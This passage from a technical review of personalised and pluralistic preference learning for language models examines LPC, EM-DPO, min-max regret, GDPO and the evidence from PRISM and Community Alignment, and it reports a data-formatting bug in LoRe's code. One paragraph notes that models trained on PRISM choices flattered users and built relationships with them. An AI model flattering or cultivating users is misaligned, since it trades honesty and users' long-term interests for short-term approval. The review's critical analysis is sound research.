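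### AlpacaEval 2 and MMLU

Gong and colleagues tested whole responses on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama3-8B-Instruct. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, compared each model's answers with those of an earlier GPT-4 Turbo.

| Loss | Length-controlled win rate, without and with codes | Raw win rate, without and with codes |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.03% → 15.31% | 13.55% → 13.57% |
| IPO | 14.44% → 15.04% | 12.96% → 13.50% |
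| SimPO | 12.77% → 15.56% | 8.12% → 9.63% |

With 805 questions, a win rate near 15% has a standard error of roughly 1.2 points, so the DPO and IPO gains are too small to distinguish from noise. The 2.8-point gain with SimPO is larger, but SimPO again has the weakest baseline, and the gain brings it level with DPO and IPO.

All six win rates are low for this model. In the original SimPO evaluation, Llama3-8B-Instruct won 26.0% of length-controlled comparisons before any further training, and 40.3% after DPO on responses it had written itself. That evaluation used an older version of the judge, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, training on UltraFeedback's original responses, many of which came from weaker models, probably made the model worse at chat, with or without codes. A small improvement in this set-up is weak evidence that the codes would help a well-trained chat model.

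On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the nine changes ranged from −0.5 to +0.7 points and averaged +0.2. All three scores for Llama3-8B fell slightly. The codes don't appear to harm general knowledge, and Gong and colleagues don't claim that the codes improve it.

### Mixed and reversed preferences

If the codes represent hidden factors, they should be most useful when the data mix several criteria. Gong and colleagues created such data for Llama3-8B from GPT-4's separate scores for each criterion. For each pair of responses, they picked one of two criteria with equal probability and marked the response that scored higher on it as the winner. One dataset mixed helpfulness with truthfulness, and the other helpfulness with honesty.

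Two datasets, three losses and an accuracy for each criterion give 12 comparisons. Accuracy rose in 11 of them, but only by 0.6 points on average. The largest change was for truthfulness with DPO, from 62.2% to 63.8%. On the ordinary labels, the same model had gained 1.5 to 2.6 points.

One would expect a small gain from this design. LPC predicts z from the prompt, but the criterion for each pair is chosen at random, so the codes contain no information about it. They can only help with other differences between prompts, such as what counts as helpful in a coding question. A better test would make the criterion depend on the prompt, for instance by using honesty for medical questions and helpfulness for requests to write fiction.

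Another experiment does put the hidden factor in the prompt. Gong and colleagues reversed a percentage of the training labels and marked the affected prompts with a special token. They trained Llama3-8B with DPO and measured accuracy on the original test pairs, which had no reversals or markers. The model with codes did better at every percentage, and its lead was larger when half the labels were reversed than when none were.

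This supports the idea that codes make it easier to learn preferences that depend on the prompt. Gong and colleagues also present it as evidence of robustness to noise, but wrong labels in real data carry no marker. The test also uses only unmarked prompts, so a model that ignored the marked pairs could score as well as one that had learned both preferences. Adding the marker to the test prompts and checking whether the model's ranking reverses would distinguish the two.

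### Clusters by data source

To see what z contains, Gong and colleagues took 100 prompts from each of UltraFeedback's six sources and computed z with the prior network of Llama3-8B. They plotted the results with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points to two dimensions while trying to keep close neighbours together. Prompts from different sources formed several distinct groups. Gong and colleagues conclude that z captures the preferences that different sources emphasise.

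But the prior network computes z from the language model's representation of the prompt, which already contains the prompt's topic and format. The sources differ greatly in both. TruthfulQA has short factual questions, while FLAN is a collection of tasks from language research. An untrained prior network or the prompt representations alone might produce similar clusters, but the paper doesn't include a plot of either.

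The sources may also differ in what GPT-4 rewarded. Cui and colleagues instructed the models that wrote UltraFeedback's responses to follow a principle such as honesty or helpfulness, and the choice of principles depended on the source. Clusters by source could therefore reflect topic, format, preference or a mixture of these.

A researcher could check this more directly using GPT-4's four separate scores. They could find which criterion best predicted the overall choice for each pair, then test whether the codes predict that criterion among prompts from a single source. Gong and colleagues do not report such a test or list the tokens that each code favours. It is still a hypothesis that each code stands for a factor behind the choices.

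### Replication and newer models

No independent replication of LPC or test of it on newer models appears to have been published. Kim and Kim cite it among methods for personalised alignment but do not include it in their experiments. The evidence therefore comes from one research group and three models from 2023 and 2024, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Results at that size may not carry over to others. In Li's experiments on GSM8K, SimPO scored about 10 points lower than DPO at 1.5 billion parameters but 2 points higher at 7 billion. A convincing replication of LPC would tune each baseline separately and remove TruthfulQA's questions from the training data.

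## Training policies for hidden annotator types

Latent Preference Coding infers z from the prompt and does not use the annotator's identity. If z instead represents which of a few hidden types an annotator belongs to, developers can train a separate policy for each type, or use what they learn about the types to train one policy for everyone.

### EM-DPO

Chidambaram and colleagues train one policy per type with EM-DPO, named after expectation–maximisation, a standard algorithm for data with a hidden variable. They assume that there are K types, that each type has its own reward function, and that the prompts an annotator sees do not depend on the annotator's type. The algorithm runs as follows:

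1. Make K copies of the reference policy and give each type k the same share of the population, s_k = 1/K.
2. For every annotator i, compute the probability of belonging to each type from all of that annotator's choices.
3. Set each type's share to the average of these probabilities over all annotators.
4. Train policy k with DPO on the whole dataset, multiplying the loss on each of annotator i's pairs by the probability that i belongs to type k.
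5. Return to step 2.

Step 2 is Bayes' rule. Write p_k(j) for the probability that policy k gives to the annotator's j-th choice, which is DPO's σ(β h_k(y_w) − β h_k(y_l)). Then

q_i(k) = s_k ∏_j p_k(j) / Σ_l s_l ∏_j p_l(j)

Because z has so few possible values, this posterior can be computed exactly without an encoder. If annotators pick a favourite among three or more responses, a softmax over the values of β h_k replaces σ.

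If the policies started as identical copies, they would stay identical. In the first round, they would all assign the same probability to any given choice, so each annotator would belong equally to all types and each policy would get the same training. Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this by first grouping annotators with K-means, a simple clustering method. They acknowledge that the result depends on this initial grouping and that the algorithm can settle on a poor solution.

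### One update for one annotator

Suppose that after some rounds there are two types, with shares of 0.6 and 0.4, and that an annotator has made three choices.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Current share | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Probability of the first choice | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Probability of the second choice | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Probability of the third choice | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Product of the four numbers | 0.134 | 0.056 |
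| Probability of belonging to the type | 71% | 29% |

All three pairs now count with weight 0.71 in the training of policy 1 and 0.29 in that of policy 2, even though policy 2 explains the third pair better. Multiplying the probabilities of all of a person's choices makes the types groups of people rather than groups of comparisons. The mixture method of Bohne and colleagues would instead treat the third pair separately and give type 2 a probability of 54% for it.

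Small differences in the probabilities that two policies give to each choice can identify an annotator's type after a few dozen choices. Suppose an annotator is equally likely to be either type at the start. If policy 1 gives each of the annotator's 32 choices a probability of 0.6 and policy 2 gives each 0.5, the annotator belongs to type 1 with a probability of 99.7%. A developer can estimate a new user's type in the same way, by running step 2 on the user's first few choices with the policies fixed.

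### Four simulated countries

Chidambaram and colleagues tested EM-DPO with Mistral-7B on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with the share of each country's respondents who gave each answer. They simulated 1,500 training users from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, with 32 questions each. For each question, they drew the user's preferred answer from the country's distribution and picked the rejected answer at random from the others. If the others were all equally likely to be picked, choices within a country follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with the logarithm of an answer's share as its reward, and the data fit EM-DPO's assumptions as well as any data could.

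The table gives preference accuracy. For methods with several policies, the figure for a country comes from the best-matching policy.

| | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one policy | 68.1% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% | 73.0% |
| K-means groups, then DPO | 70.2% | 71.8% | 74.7% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| EM-DPO | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% | 73.5% |
| DPO with the true countries | 70.3% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% | 74.0% |

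EM-DPO improved predictions for Britain, the smallest group, by about three points and made them slightly worse for Indonesia and Mexico. Even knowing every user's country added only one point on average, so there was little to gain. If each figure rests on the 256 evaluation examples listed in the settings, its standard error is nearly three points. The test also did not cover working out which policy to serve a new user from their choices, which matters in use.

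EM-DPO clearly widened the reward gap between chosen and rejected answers, to 1.62 for Pakistan compared with 1.19 for ordinary DPO and 1.18 for DPO with the true countries. The wider gap is more likely due to longer training, since EM-DPO ran for five rounds. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that EM-DPO found hidden structure within countries, but all simulated users from one country draw from the same distribution, so there are no subgroups to find.

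The number of types, K, must be set before training. Chidambaram and colleagues tried several values on validation users with many recorded choices, and chose four because the reward gaps grew little beyond that. They also chose four for the personality data described earlier, which had three true types. Memory use grows in proportion to K, and computing time grows at least as fast. If each DPO run takes 15 minutes on eight H100 processors, training four types for five rounds would take about five hours with the runs done one after another.

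Separate policies can be worth training when the objectives differ greatly. In the film-review test by Bohne and colleagues, three full models scored 0.465 on grammar, nearly twice as much as three output layers on a shared model. The best output layer for each criterion beat the mixture of all three, so sending each user to the right policy would have worked better there than blending the policies.

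Expectation–maximisation can also be used to infer types unrelated to taste. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) use it to infer how attentive each chatbot user is when choosing the better of two answers. The answers come from models of different strength, so careful users should favour the stronger model, while careless ones pick at random. The method then keeps only the careful users' choices. Like RE-PO, the filter can treat an unusual taste, here a dislike of the stronger model's style, as a bad label.

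### Combining the policies by min-max regret

When the developer can't tell a user's type, or wants to deploy only one model, Chidambaram and colleagues combine the K policies by a fairness rule. The regret of type k under a policy π is the reward that the type loses by not having its own policy π_k:

R_k(π) = E_{π_k}[r_k] − E_π[r_k]

The combined policy minimizes the largest regret, with a KL penalty to keep it near the reference policy. This doesn't require a reward model because β log(π_k / π_ref) can replace r_k, as in DPO.

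To use the least compute, the developer can keep the existing policies and choose only how often to use each. Suppose type A has a regret of 4 when it gets B's policy, and type B has a regret of 1 when it gets A's. Using A's policy 80% of the time gives both types a regret of 0.8, and any other proportion gives one of them a higher regret. This proportion does not depend on how common each type is. If the types are equally common, always using A's policy would lower the average regret from 0.8 to 0.5, but type B would bear all of it.

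The experiments used another version, which trains a new policy by alternating between weighted DPO and an update that gives more weight to annotators whose types have high regret. The table shows the largest regret of any inferred type.

| | GlobalOpinionQA | Personality data |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max policy | 1.73 | 3.44 |
| Ordinary DPO | 3.18 | 4.14 |
| Equal mix of the type policies | 3.54 | 6.26 |

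Compared with ordinary DPO, the rule cut the largest regret by 46% on the survey data and by 17% on the personality data. These figures depend on EM-DPO having found the right types, because the reward used to measure each type's regret comes from that type's own policy. If EM-DPO finds a type that doesn't exist, the rule treats it the same as a real one and will lower other types' reward to reduce its regret.

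The min-max policy reached zero regret for three of the four types in the survey data, but those types did not necessarily get their ideal policy. Each type's own policy maximises reward minus a KL penalty, so a policy that moves further from the reference can match or exceed its reward. The min-max policy had plenty of opportunity to move, since its training used 160,000 pairs (20 rounds of 250 batches of 32), while the survey dataset contains 48,000.

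### Rankings instead of annotator records

*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) fits types to rankings of several responses, with no record of who made each one. Each type has a Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices, first of the favourite among all the responses, then of the favourite among the rest, and so on. Training alternates between the same two steps as EM-DPO, but assigns each ranking to a type separately. The policies share one language model and differ only in small added modules called adapters.

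Full rankings of four responses can reveal differences between populations that comparisons of two or three responses cannot. In one population, half the people rank the responses A, B, C, D and the other half B, A, D, C. In another, half rank them A, B, D, C and the other half B, A, C, D. Every comparison of two or three responses has the same results in both populations, because both split evenly on A against B and on C against D, and everyone puts A and B above C and D. A full ranking also shows whether the people who prefer A to B prefer C to D. Two pairwise choices by the same identified person would show this too, which is why EM-DPO can work with pairs if it has enough of them from each annotator.

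Li and colleagues adapt an earlier theorem to show that if annotators rank m responses and m ≤ 2k − 1, some mixtures of k types cannot be told apart. This is compatible with the generic result for two types given earlier, because that result allows exceptions. In their simulation with a small Qwen model, sorting annotators by pairwise choices was no better than guessing for three or four types, but longer rankings recovered the types.

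Since long rankings are expensive to collect, MoPLEx adds responses generated by the base model and places them, unranked, below the ones that annotators judged. Li and colleagues prove that the types become identifiable if there are at least k added responses with distinct scores. But the proof assumes we know how often every partial ranking of the enlarged set occurs, including rankings with a generated response at the top. Those frequencies are never observed, because no annotator judged the generated responses. The added responses may still help as a kind of regularisation, but they contain no new information about anyone's preferences.

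According to the abstract, MoPLEx improved clustering accuracy by 43.7% and ranking accuracy by 15.2% on average over a single ranking model or a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. The two datasets were UltraFeedback, where a "type" is one of GPT-4's scoring criteria, and PERSONA, which consists of simulated personas.

### Correcting DPO for disagreement

In February 2025, Shirali and colleagues objected that EM-DPO is complicated, has no guarantees and needs extra assumptions to make its types identifiable. Chidambaram and colleagues addressed the last point in the October 2025 revision of their paper with the theorem on choices among three responses, but the training algorithm is still not guaranteed to find the right types.

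Shirali and colleagues want one policy that maximises the average reward across types. Ordinary DPO misses this target because it treats the share of people who prefer a response as σ of the average reward gap, when the share is really the average of σ over the types' gaps. Their first remedy adds the next term of a Taylor expansion. With h for the policy's implied gap and V for the variance of the gap across types, the predicted share becomes

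σ(h) + (α/2) σ″(h) V

Theory suggests setting α = 1, and α = 0 gives ordinary DPO. The second derivative σ″ is negative when h is positive, so disagreement moves the prediction towards 50%.

The effect appears in the example from the start of this reference, where half the users have a gap of 2 and half are indifferent. The average gap is 1, the variance is 1, and 69% of choices go to the first response. DPO fits a gap of 0.80 to that 69%, while the corrected formula gives 1.03, which is much closer to the true average.

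Estimating V requires a dataset that links at least two choices by the same annotator. The correction works best for moderate disagreement. With an average gap of 1 and a variance of 17, the formula gives a negative probability, so Shirali and colleagues set a small positive minimum before taking the logarithm.

The correction was tested in an artificial world with 40 prompts, 40 responses and three types of user, not on a language model. The best policy there favours two groups of responses on either side of a compromise, but DPO favoured the compromise. With α = 1, the corrected policy preferred the two outer groups, and larger values of α brought it closer to the best policy.

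### Learning only from unanimous pairs

The second remedy needs much more information: for every pair, one choice from each type. It then discards every pair on which the types disagree and trains on the rest with the loss

−log σ(U · (β h(y_w) − β h(y_l)))

where U is the number of types and h(y) is again DPO's log-ratio. The loss is DPO's with the gap multiplied by U.

To see why this recovers the average, let Δ_u be type u's reward gap between the first response and the second. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds that type u picks the first response are e^(Δ_u). Multiplying these odds across types gives the odds that all types pick the first response rather than all picking the second. The product is e raised to the sum of the gaps, and that sum is U times the average gap. In the two-type example, both types pick the first response 44% of the time and both pick the second 6% of the time. The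 ratio is about 7.4, or e², so the two gaps sum to 2 and their average is 1.

The other half of the pairs in this example are discarded. With ten types that are all indifferent, only one pair in 512 would be kept. Shirali and colleagues proved that, when there are more than three types, a loss must ignore every pair on which the annotators disagree if it is a sum over pairs, depends on the responses only through the policy and the reference policy, and finds the best policy given unlimited data.

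The theorem requires more than two types, but the two-type case illustrates the difficulty. The odds that type 1 picks the first response and type 2 the second, rather than the other way around, are e^(Δ_1 − Δ_2). Disagreements therefore provide information about how the types differ, while the policy represents only their average.

### The test on Llama-3-8B

Shirali and colleagues tried the unanimous-pairs loss on Llama-3-8B with prompts and responses from HH-RLHF. They replaced the human labels with choices by three simulated annotator types, one preferring long texts, one short and one medium-length. They then measured how often a trained model ranked two test responses in the same order as the true average reward.

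| | Ordinary training | Unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained directly | 67.4% | 71.7% |
| Reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% |

Both improved by 4.3 points, or 368 test pairs. However, the experiment avoids the method's main drawback, which is losing pairs when annotators disagree. For each pair, the researchers redrew choices from the three types until all three agreed, which would not be possible with real annotators. Some of the improvement could also come simply from unanimous labels being less noisy than single ones, because the average gap counts three times. Ordinary DPO on the majority vote of three annotators would have been a useful comparison.

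The reward model beats the directly trained policy by 22 points, a far larger margin than the gain from the new loss. This favours the third method that Shirali and colleagues propose, which fits a reward model for each type, averages the rewards, relabels the preference pairs with the average, and runs ordinary DPO on the relabelled pairs. It uses all the data and still avoids reinforcement learning, but developers have to train and store a reward model for each type.

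If relabelling always makes the response with the higher average reward the winner, the new labels are unanimous and DPO drives the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards towards infinity, which is the weakness IPO was designed to fix. Choosing that response only with probability σ(Δ), where σ is the logistic function and Δ is the difference in average reward, avoids this. The average rewards could come from the personal reward functions described earlier.

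### Predicting a belief before answering

A single policy can also try to reproduce the whole spread of opinion. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, introduce Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO), in which the model first writes a belief b, such as "somewhat good job", and then an answer that expresses it:

p(y | x) = Σ_b p(b | x) p(y | b, x)

One part of the loss trains the model to predict beliefs in the same proportions as the group holds them. The other part is DPO with the belief added to the prompt, so that answers for different beliefs no longer compete.

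Yao and colleagues built training data from GlobalOpinionQA and used GPT-3.5 to write the answers. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon distance between the predicted and actual distributions of opinions for Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. The distance is zero when the two distributions are equal.

| | United States | Pakistan | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.122 | 0.126 | 0.137 |
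| DPO | 0.352 | 0.328 | 0.386 |
| GDPO | 0.068 | 0.083 | 0.087 |

DPO moved the model away from the real distribution of beliefs. Its objective is enough to explain this, though Yao and colleagues attribute it to conflicting pairs that cancel out. If the rejected belief is drawn evenly from the other beliefs, the reward of a belief is the logarithm of its share, and DPO's ideal policy multiplies the reference probability by the share raised to the power 1/β. With β = 0.1, a belief that is seven times as common as another gets a factor about 280 million times as large. GDPO does better largely because its first term trains directly on the target distribution, and that term alone closed most of the distance.

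The link between belief and answer is weaker. GPT-4o judged that the American model's answer contained the predicted belief in only 58% of cases after GDPO and 47% after DPO. GDPO also did best on a second task with real Amazon film reviews, where the belief was a rating from 1 to 5.

The beliefs are labels in the training data, so GDPO does not infer a latent factor. It also needs a separate model for each group. Yao and colleagues suggest that future work treat beliefs as latent variables. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) pursues a related goal without group labels. It estimates the population's make-up from pairwise choices and gives each group influence in proportion to its size. The paper describes this estimation problem as ill-conditioned, consistent with the impossibility results above, and its method has to select one of many possible solutions.

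### One policy per type, the average, or the worst-off

These methods define a good outcome differently. Suppose 70% of users are type A and 30% are type B, and the policy must choose one of three responses to give everyone.

| Response | Type A | Type B | Average reward | Lowest reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 0 | 4.2 | 0 | 3 |
| Y | 4 | 1 | 3.1 | 1 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 3 | 2.3 | 2 | 4 |

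X has the highest average, Z is best for the worst-off type, and Y has the smallest maximum regret. Training one policy per type gives each type its first choice, X for A and Z for B.

That makes separate policies attractive wherever a service can learn a user's type. Shirali and colleagues give two reasons to want a single policy anyway. The type may be unknown when the user arrives, and on some questions a shared standard of truth or safety may matter more than individual taste.

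Shirali and colleagues, like Aouad and colleagues, defend maximising the average reward when training a single policy. Aouad and colleagues appeal to John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which supports adding up individual utilities, and to economists' long use of such sums. Shirali and colleagues argue, as described earlier, that adding a constant to one type's rewards should not change the result. In the example, adding 5 to type B's rewards would change the response with the highest minimum reward from Z to X, which counts against MaxMin-RLHF, an earlier method that maximises the reward of the worst-off group.

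Min-max regret avoids that objection because an added constant cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. However, removing a response that the rule did not choose can change its choice between the others, a fault it shares with Borda count. If Z were unavailable, type B's best reward would fall from 3 to 1, and X would have the smallest maximum regret instead of Y. Maximizing the average avoids this problem, but it allows any loss to a minority if the majority gains enough.

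More data cannot settle which of these goals is right. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out that every training loss acts as a rule for combining preferences, whether or not its designers meant it to. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of rule a social and policy question and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people extra weight. They also advise against using trained policies to represent what a population wants, even when the averaging is correct. GDPO, by contrast, is meant to reflect the opinions of a group.

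## Whether personal factors show up in real people's choices

Most of the gains described so far came from simulated users, whose tastes the researchers had built in. There is less evidence from real people, and it is less encouraging. In some studies, personal weights improve predictions of people's choices by a point or two, but the study that most carefully isolated the personal part found no improvement.

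### Real and simulated users

PRISM contains the judgments of 1,500 people from 75 countries who talked to chatbots in 2023. Each participant wrote an opening prompt, saw answers from up to four of 21 language models, and rated them on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *PRISM-X*). This produced 68,371 ratings but only 8,011 conversations, about five per person. The sample leans towards white, Western and English-speaking people. The models were instructed to keep answers under 50 words, so the ratings can show little about people's tastes in length and detail.

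Community Alignment is larger, with 15,000 participants in five countries. It also records who made each choice, and some participants made hundreds.

PersonalLLM uses real prompts and responses but simulates its users. Ten existing reward models score eight responses to each prompt, and each simulated user is a random set of weights on those ten scores. The user prefers the response with the highest weighted score and rejects the one with the lowest. Every user therefore fits the linear factor model exactly, with ten factors and no noise. A method's success on PersonalLLM is little evidence that real people's tastes have the same form.

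### Separating the shared part from the personal part

Reward Basis Decomposition, the method of Eldagla and colleagues, starts from the linear factor model and splits each user's weights in two:

r_u(x, y) = (w̄ + δ_u) · φ(x, y)

All users share w̄, and δ_u describes how user u departs from it. The factors φ come from a frozen reward model with 8 billion parameters. Training separately penalises the sizes of the shared reward and the personal departures. After training, a researcher can set every δ_u to zero and measure how much accuracy the model loses.

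Personal factors did not measurably improve predictions on the Community Alignment dataset. Eldagla and colleagues tested 200 users, with a median of 225 pairs each, and repeated the test with five random seeds and between 1 and 20 factors. The full model correctly predicted about 67% of held-out choices, three percentage points more than the pretrained reward model. The personal part changed accuracy by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, or less than a tenth of a point. Results varied so little between runs that a gain of even one point would have been noticeable.

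The penalty on personal departures might have hidden a real effect, so Eldagla and colleagues tried nine penalty strengths, including zero, and the result stayed the same. They also looked separately at the 141 users with at least 200 pairs and the 37 with at least 250, and found no gain for either group.

Adding a personal part did not improve predictions for new users either. The shared part alone predicted 66.6% of the choices of 60 people who were not in the training data. Adding a personal part lowered this to 65.4% when it was fitted to five of their choices, and to 66.1% when it was fitted to 50.

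PRISM has roughly a tenth as much data per person. On both datasets, Eldagla and colleagues compared predictions from a user's own reward function with predictions from another, randomly chosen user's. The user's own function should do better if the fitted weights captured anything personal, but the difference was about zero.

### Planted tastes

A null result can mean that personal tastes are absent or that the method cannot find them. To check the second possibility, Eldagla and colleagues planted tastes in two datasets.

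One dataset has 60 simulated personas, each of whom likes some properties of a text and dislikes others. All the personas judge the same 1,200 responses, so a single reward cannot succeed by detecting which persona a response was written for. The other uses the real embeddings from PRISM. Eldagla and colleagues divided the users into two groups with opposite tastes and altered the embeddings so that each group's chosen responses scored higher on its own taste.

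| Data | Accuracy with one reward for everybody | Accuracy with the user's own reward |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated personas | 52% | 91% |
| PRISM, nothing planted | 57% | 54% |
| PRISM, planted taste | 57% | 88% |

The method found the planted tastes, using only 15 pairs per user in the PRISM case, which rules out a simple failure of the software or the optimisation. But neither control shows how faint a taste the method could detect, because the planted tastes were strong. The weakest one reported for PRISM shifted the difference between two responses' embeddings by half the typical length of such a difference. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction normally accounts for about 1/64 of that length, so the planted signal was about 32 times the normal size. The personas' choices were also free of noise, because Eldagla and colleagues left out pairs about which a persona was nearly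 indifferent.

Even for the personas, the method was better at predicting choices than at telling individuals apart. It matched about half of the personas to another persona's tastes.

Eldagla and colleagues' null result covers one linear model, one pretrained reward model and two datasets, and they do not present it as proof that individual preferences are absent. Real people may have weaker personal tastes than the planted ones, or tastes that the embeddings encode differently.

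### The fault in LoRe's code

LoRe, which also gives each user weights on shared reward functions, had reported much better results on real data. When Eldagla and colleagues ran its released code, they found that a preparation step stored each chosen response as text but each rejected response as a Python list. The reward model therefore received a rejected "Yes" as ['Yes'] and a chosen "Yes" without the brackets and quotation marks.

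The model could pick the winner by checking for brackets. The held-out pairs had the same flaw, so they didn't expose this shortcut, and accuracy was about 0.98. Once both responses had the same format, accuracy fell to about 0.59, the same as the pretrained reward model's.

Private correspondence with LoRe's developers indicated that this fault affected the published accuracies. The published figure for PRISM was 71%, well short of 98%, so it is unclear how much the fault contributed to it.

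The code contained a second error. LoRe can keep its reward functions close to the pretrained model's, but the code loaded part of an internal layer instead of the pretrained reward function. With both errors corrected, LoRe overfitted badly on Community Alignment. It reproduced 99.5% of the training choices but predicted only 61% of held-out ones, about three percentage points below the pretrained reward model.

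### Six methods on the same data

Lee and colleagues compared their method, variational reward factorization (VRF), with a single reward and four earlier personalized methods. The table gives preference accuracy on PersonalLLM. In the most diverse setting, nearly all of a user's weight falls on one of the ten reward models. Each known user supplied 45 training choices, and each new user supplied nine.

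| Method | Most diverse, known users | Most diverse, new users | Least diverse, all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 90.3% | 90.5% | 94.7% |
| VPL | 86.4% | 86.9% | 91.6% |
| PAL | 88.8% | 89.3% | 92.9% |
| LoRe | 89.4% | 88.6% | 92.6% |
| PReF | 94.4% | 81.1% | 92.3% |
| VRF | 95.6% | 95.1% | 96.6% |

A single reward does well even when users are very different, probably because each pair compares the best of eight responses with the worst, and most users agree about those. That leaves about ten points for personalisation to gain. Three of the earlier methods did worse than the single reward in every column. PReF learned the tastes of known users but did poorly with new ones. Personal factors exist in these data by construction, so a method's failure to beat a single reward is weak evidence that there are no personal tastes.

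The results for real people are closer together. In TL;DR, 40 annotators chose between summaries, and the known annotators supplied 150 training choices each. In PRISM, known and new users each supplied about nine.

| Method | TL;DR | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 60.9% | 60.1% |
| VPL | 57.7% | 59.2% |
| PAL | 61.2% | 60.8% |
| VRF | 62.9% | 61.8% |

No earlier method clearly beat the single reward on PRISM. LoRe had an advantage on TL;DR when known annotators supplied 100 choices, at 61.3% against 59.5%. VRF's 1.7-point lead on PRISM is probably real, because it is several times the variation between its five runs.

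It is less certain that the lead comes from knowing the user, because VRF also discounts pairs on which its reward functions disagree. Without that discount, VRF beat the single reward by 2.2 points on the most diverse version of PersonalLLM, roughly tied with it on TL;DR, and scored 1.9 points lower on PRISM. The settings were chosen for the full method, which may have put this version at a disadvantage, but its results show no sign that personal weights alone help on PRISM.

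For new PRISM users, VRF's lead over PAL, its closest competitor, was also largest (1.9 points) when the model had seen only one choice from the user. One choice reveals very little about a person, so a better set of shared reward functions could produce this pattern without any personalisation. Scoring each user with somebody else's weights, as Eldagla and colleagues did, would help to settle the question, but Lee and colleagues do not report this comparison.

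### Asking the same people again

Preference accuracy measures how well a model predicts old choices. Kirk and colleagues tested whether people prefer the answers of a model trained on their own choices. Two years after PRISM, they recruited 530 of its participants again, from 52 countries, and had each one talk to four models without knowing which was which:

- Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without further training.
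- The same model after DPO on everybody's PRISM choices.
- A personalised version, also trained on everybody's choices, which received an additional vector for each user.
- A Llama model whose prompt contained a description of the user.

The personalised version uses P-DPO. Each user's vector is a weighted sum of shared vectors, with weights much like those on a reward basis, and the model processes it as ten artificial tokens placed before the prompt. The loss combines two DPO terms, one with the user's own vector and one with a generic vector also used for new users.

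Participants preferred both models trained on PRISM to the untrained model and to the one with a description in its prompt. Personalisation added only marginally to the gain from training on pooled choices. PReF's test with 28 volunteers did not compare personalisation with pooled training. Participants' tastes may have changed in two years, which would reduce the benefit of personal vectors more than the benefit of pooled training.

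Some of the preferences people shared may not serve them well. The models trained on PRISM wrote longer answers, flattered users more and did more to build a relationship with them. Participants favored this behavior in short conversations, but Kirk and colleagues warn that it could be harmful over time.

The researchers also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users ranked the four models in roughly the same order as the real ones, but they predicted a person's judgments far less well than that person's own repeated judgments did. They also chose different topics, resembled one another more than real people do, and were more influenced by an answer's position on the screen. Simulated users may therefore be adequate for comparing models on average, but they are poorly suited to studying how individuals differ.

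### Explanations for the small personal effect

Scarce data may explain why personal factors brought no gain on PRISM, where each person contributed about five conversations. It is a less likely explanation for Community Alignment, where even users with more than 200 choices showed no gain. In PRISM, 15 pairs per user were enough to detect the planted taste, so more data would help only if real tastes are much weaker than the planted one.

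Noise makes any personal effect look smaller. If a fraction ε of a person's choices are the reverse of their true preferences, every difference in accuracy is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. With a quarter of choices reversed, a true gain of four points is measured as two. But the shared reward already predicts 67% of choices on Community Alignment, so at most about a third can be random reversals, and at least a third of any true gain should still show up in the measurements. Noise in the training choices is more damaging because it also makes the personal weights harder to estimate.

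The embeddings may also lack the relevant information. Eldagla and colleagues took theirs from a reward model trained on pooled preferences, and Barreto and colleagues found that kind of model to be a poor basis for personalisation in their test. The planted tastes cannot test this explanation, because Eldagla and colleagues defined them as directions in the same embeddings. Lee and colleagues found a small gain when they retrained the whole language model. Using a larger model seems to help little on its own, since one 13 times as large raised VRF's accuracy on PRISM by only 0.7 points.

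Perhaps people agree about most of the pairs they see. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, a 2026 survey, gives an example from PRISM. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office years before, and another correctly named Cyril Ramaphosa. Hardly anyone would prefer the first answer as a matter of personal taste. Lee and colleagues built their PRISM pairs from the highest- and lowest-rated responses to each prompt, which probably makes such clear cases more common.

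The shared reward fitted to Community Alignment also predicted new users' choices as well as those of users in the training data. This is consistent with widely shared tastes, although an average over many people can predict new users' choices well even when individuals differ. The shared reward is not universal, though. When Eldagla and colleagues applied the shared reward from PRISM to Community Alignment, it predicted 59.8% of choices, compared with 70.5% for the reward fitted to Community Alignment itself.

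Finally, the prompt may already reveal much of what is personal. Kirk and colleagues point out that pooled training can learn which answers suit the people who tend to ask a given kind of question. For example, a model can give nurses more clinical detail because their questions sound clinical. This adaptation doesn't use a personal weight, so it remains when δ_u is set to zero.

Of these explanations, too few choices seems the least likely for Community Alignment. The existing experiments cannot distinguish between the others. Adding simulated tastes of decreasing strength to the data would show how weak a taste can be before the method misses it, and asking people the same question twice would show how much of their disagreement is noise.

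### Putting names to factors

A factor that improves predictions is more useful if developers know what it measures. Eldagla and colleagues tried to describe the shared reward, which doesn't have the ambiguity of individual axes. They had a language model write pairs of responses that differed in one concept, such as confidence or formatting. They averaged the differences between the paired responses' embeddings to get a direction for that concept, then used its cosine with the shared reward's direction to measure how closely the two align.

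Seven of eleven concepts aligned with the shared reward more than expected by chance, but only slightly. Confidence had the highest cosine, 0.077, which means that 0.6% of the reward's direction (the cosine squared) lies along that concept. Length did not explain these results, since picking the response with more words predicted only 50.8% of choices.

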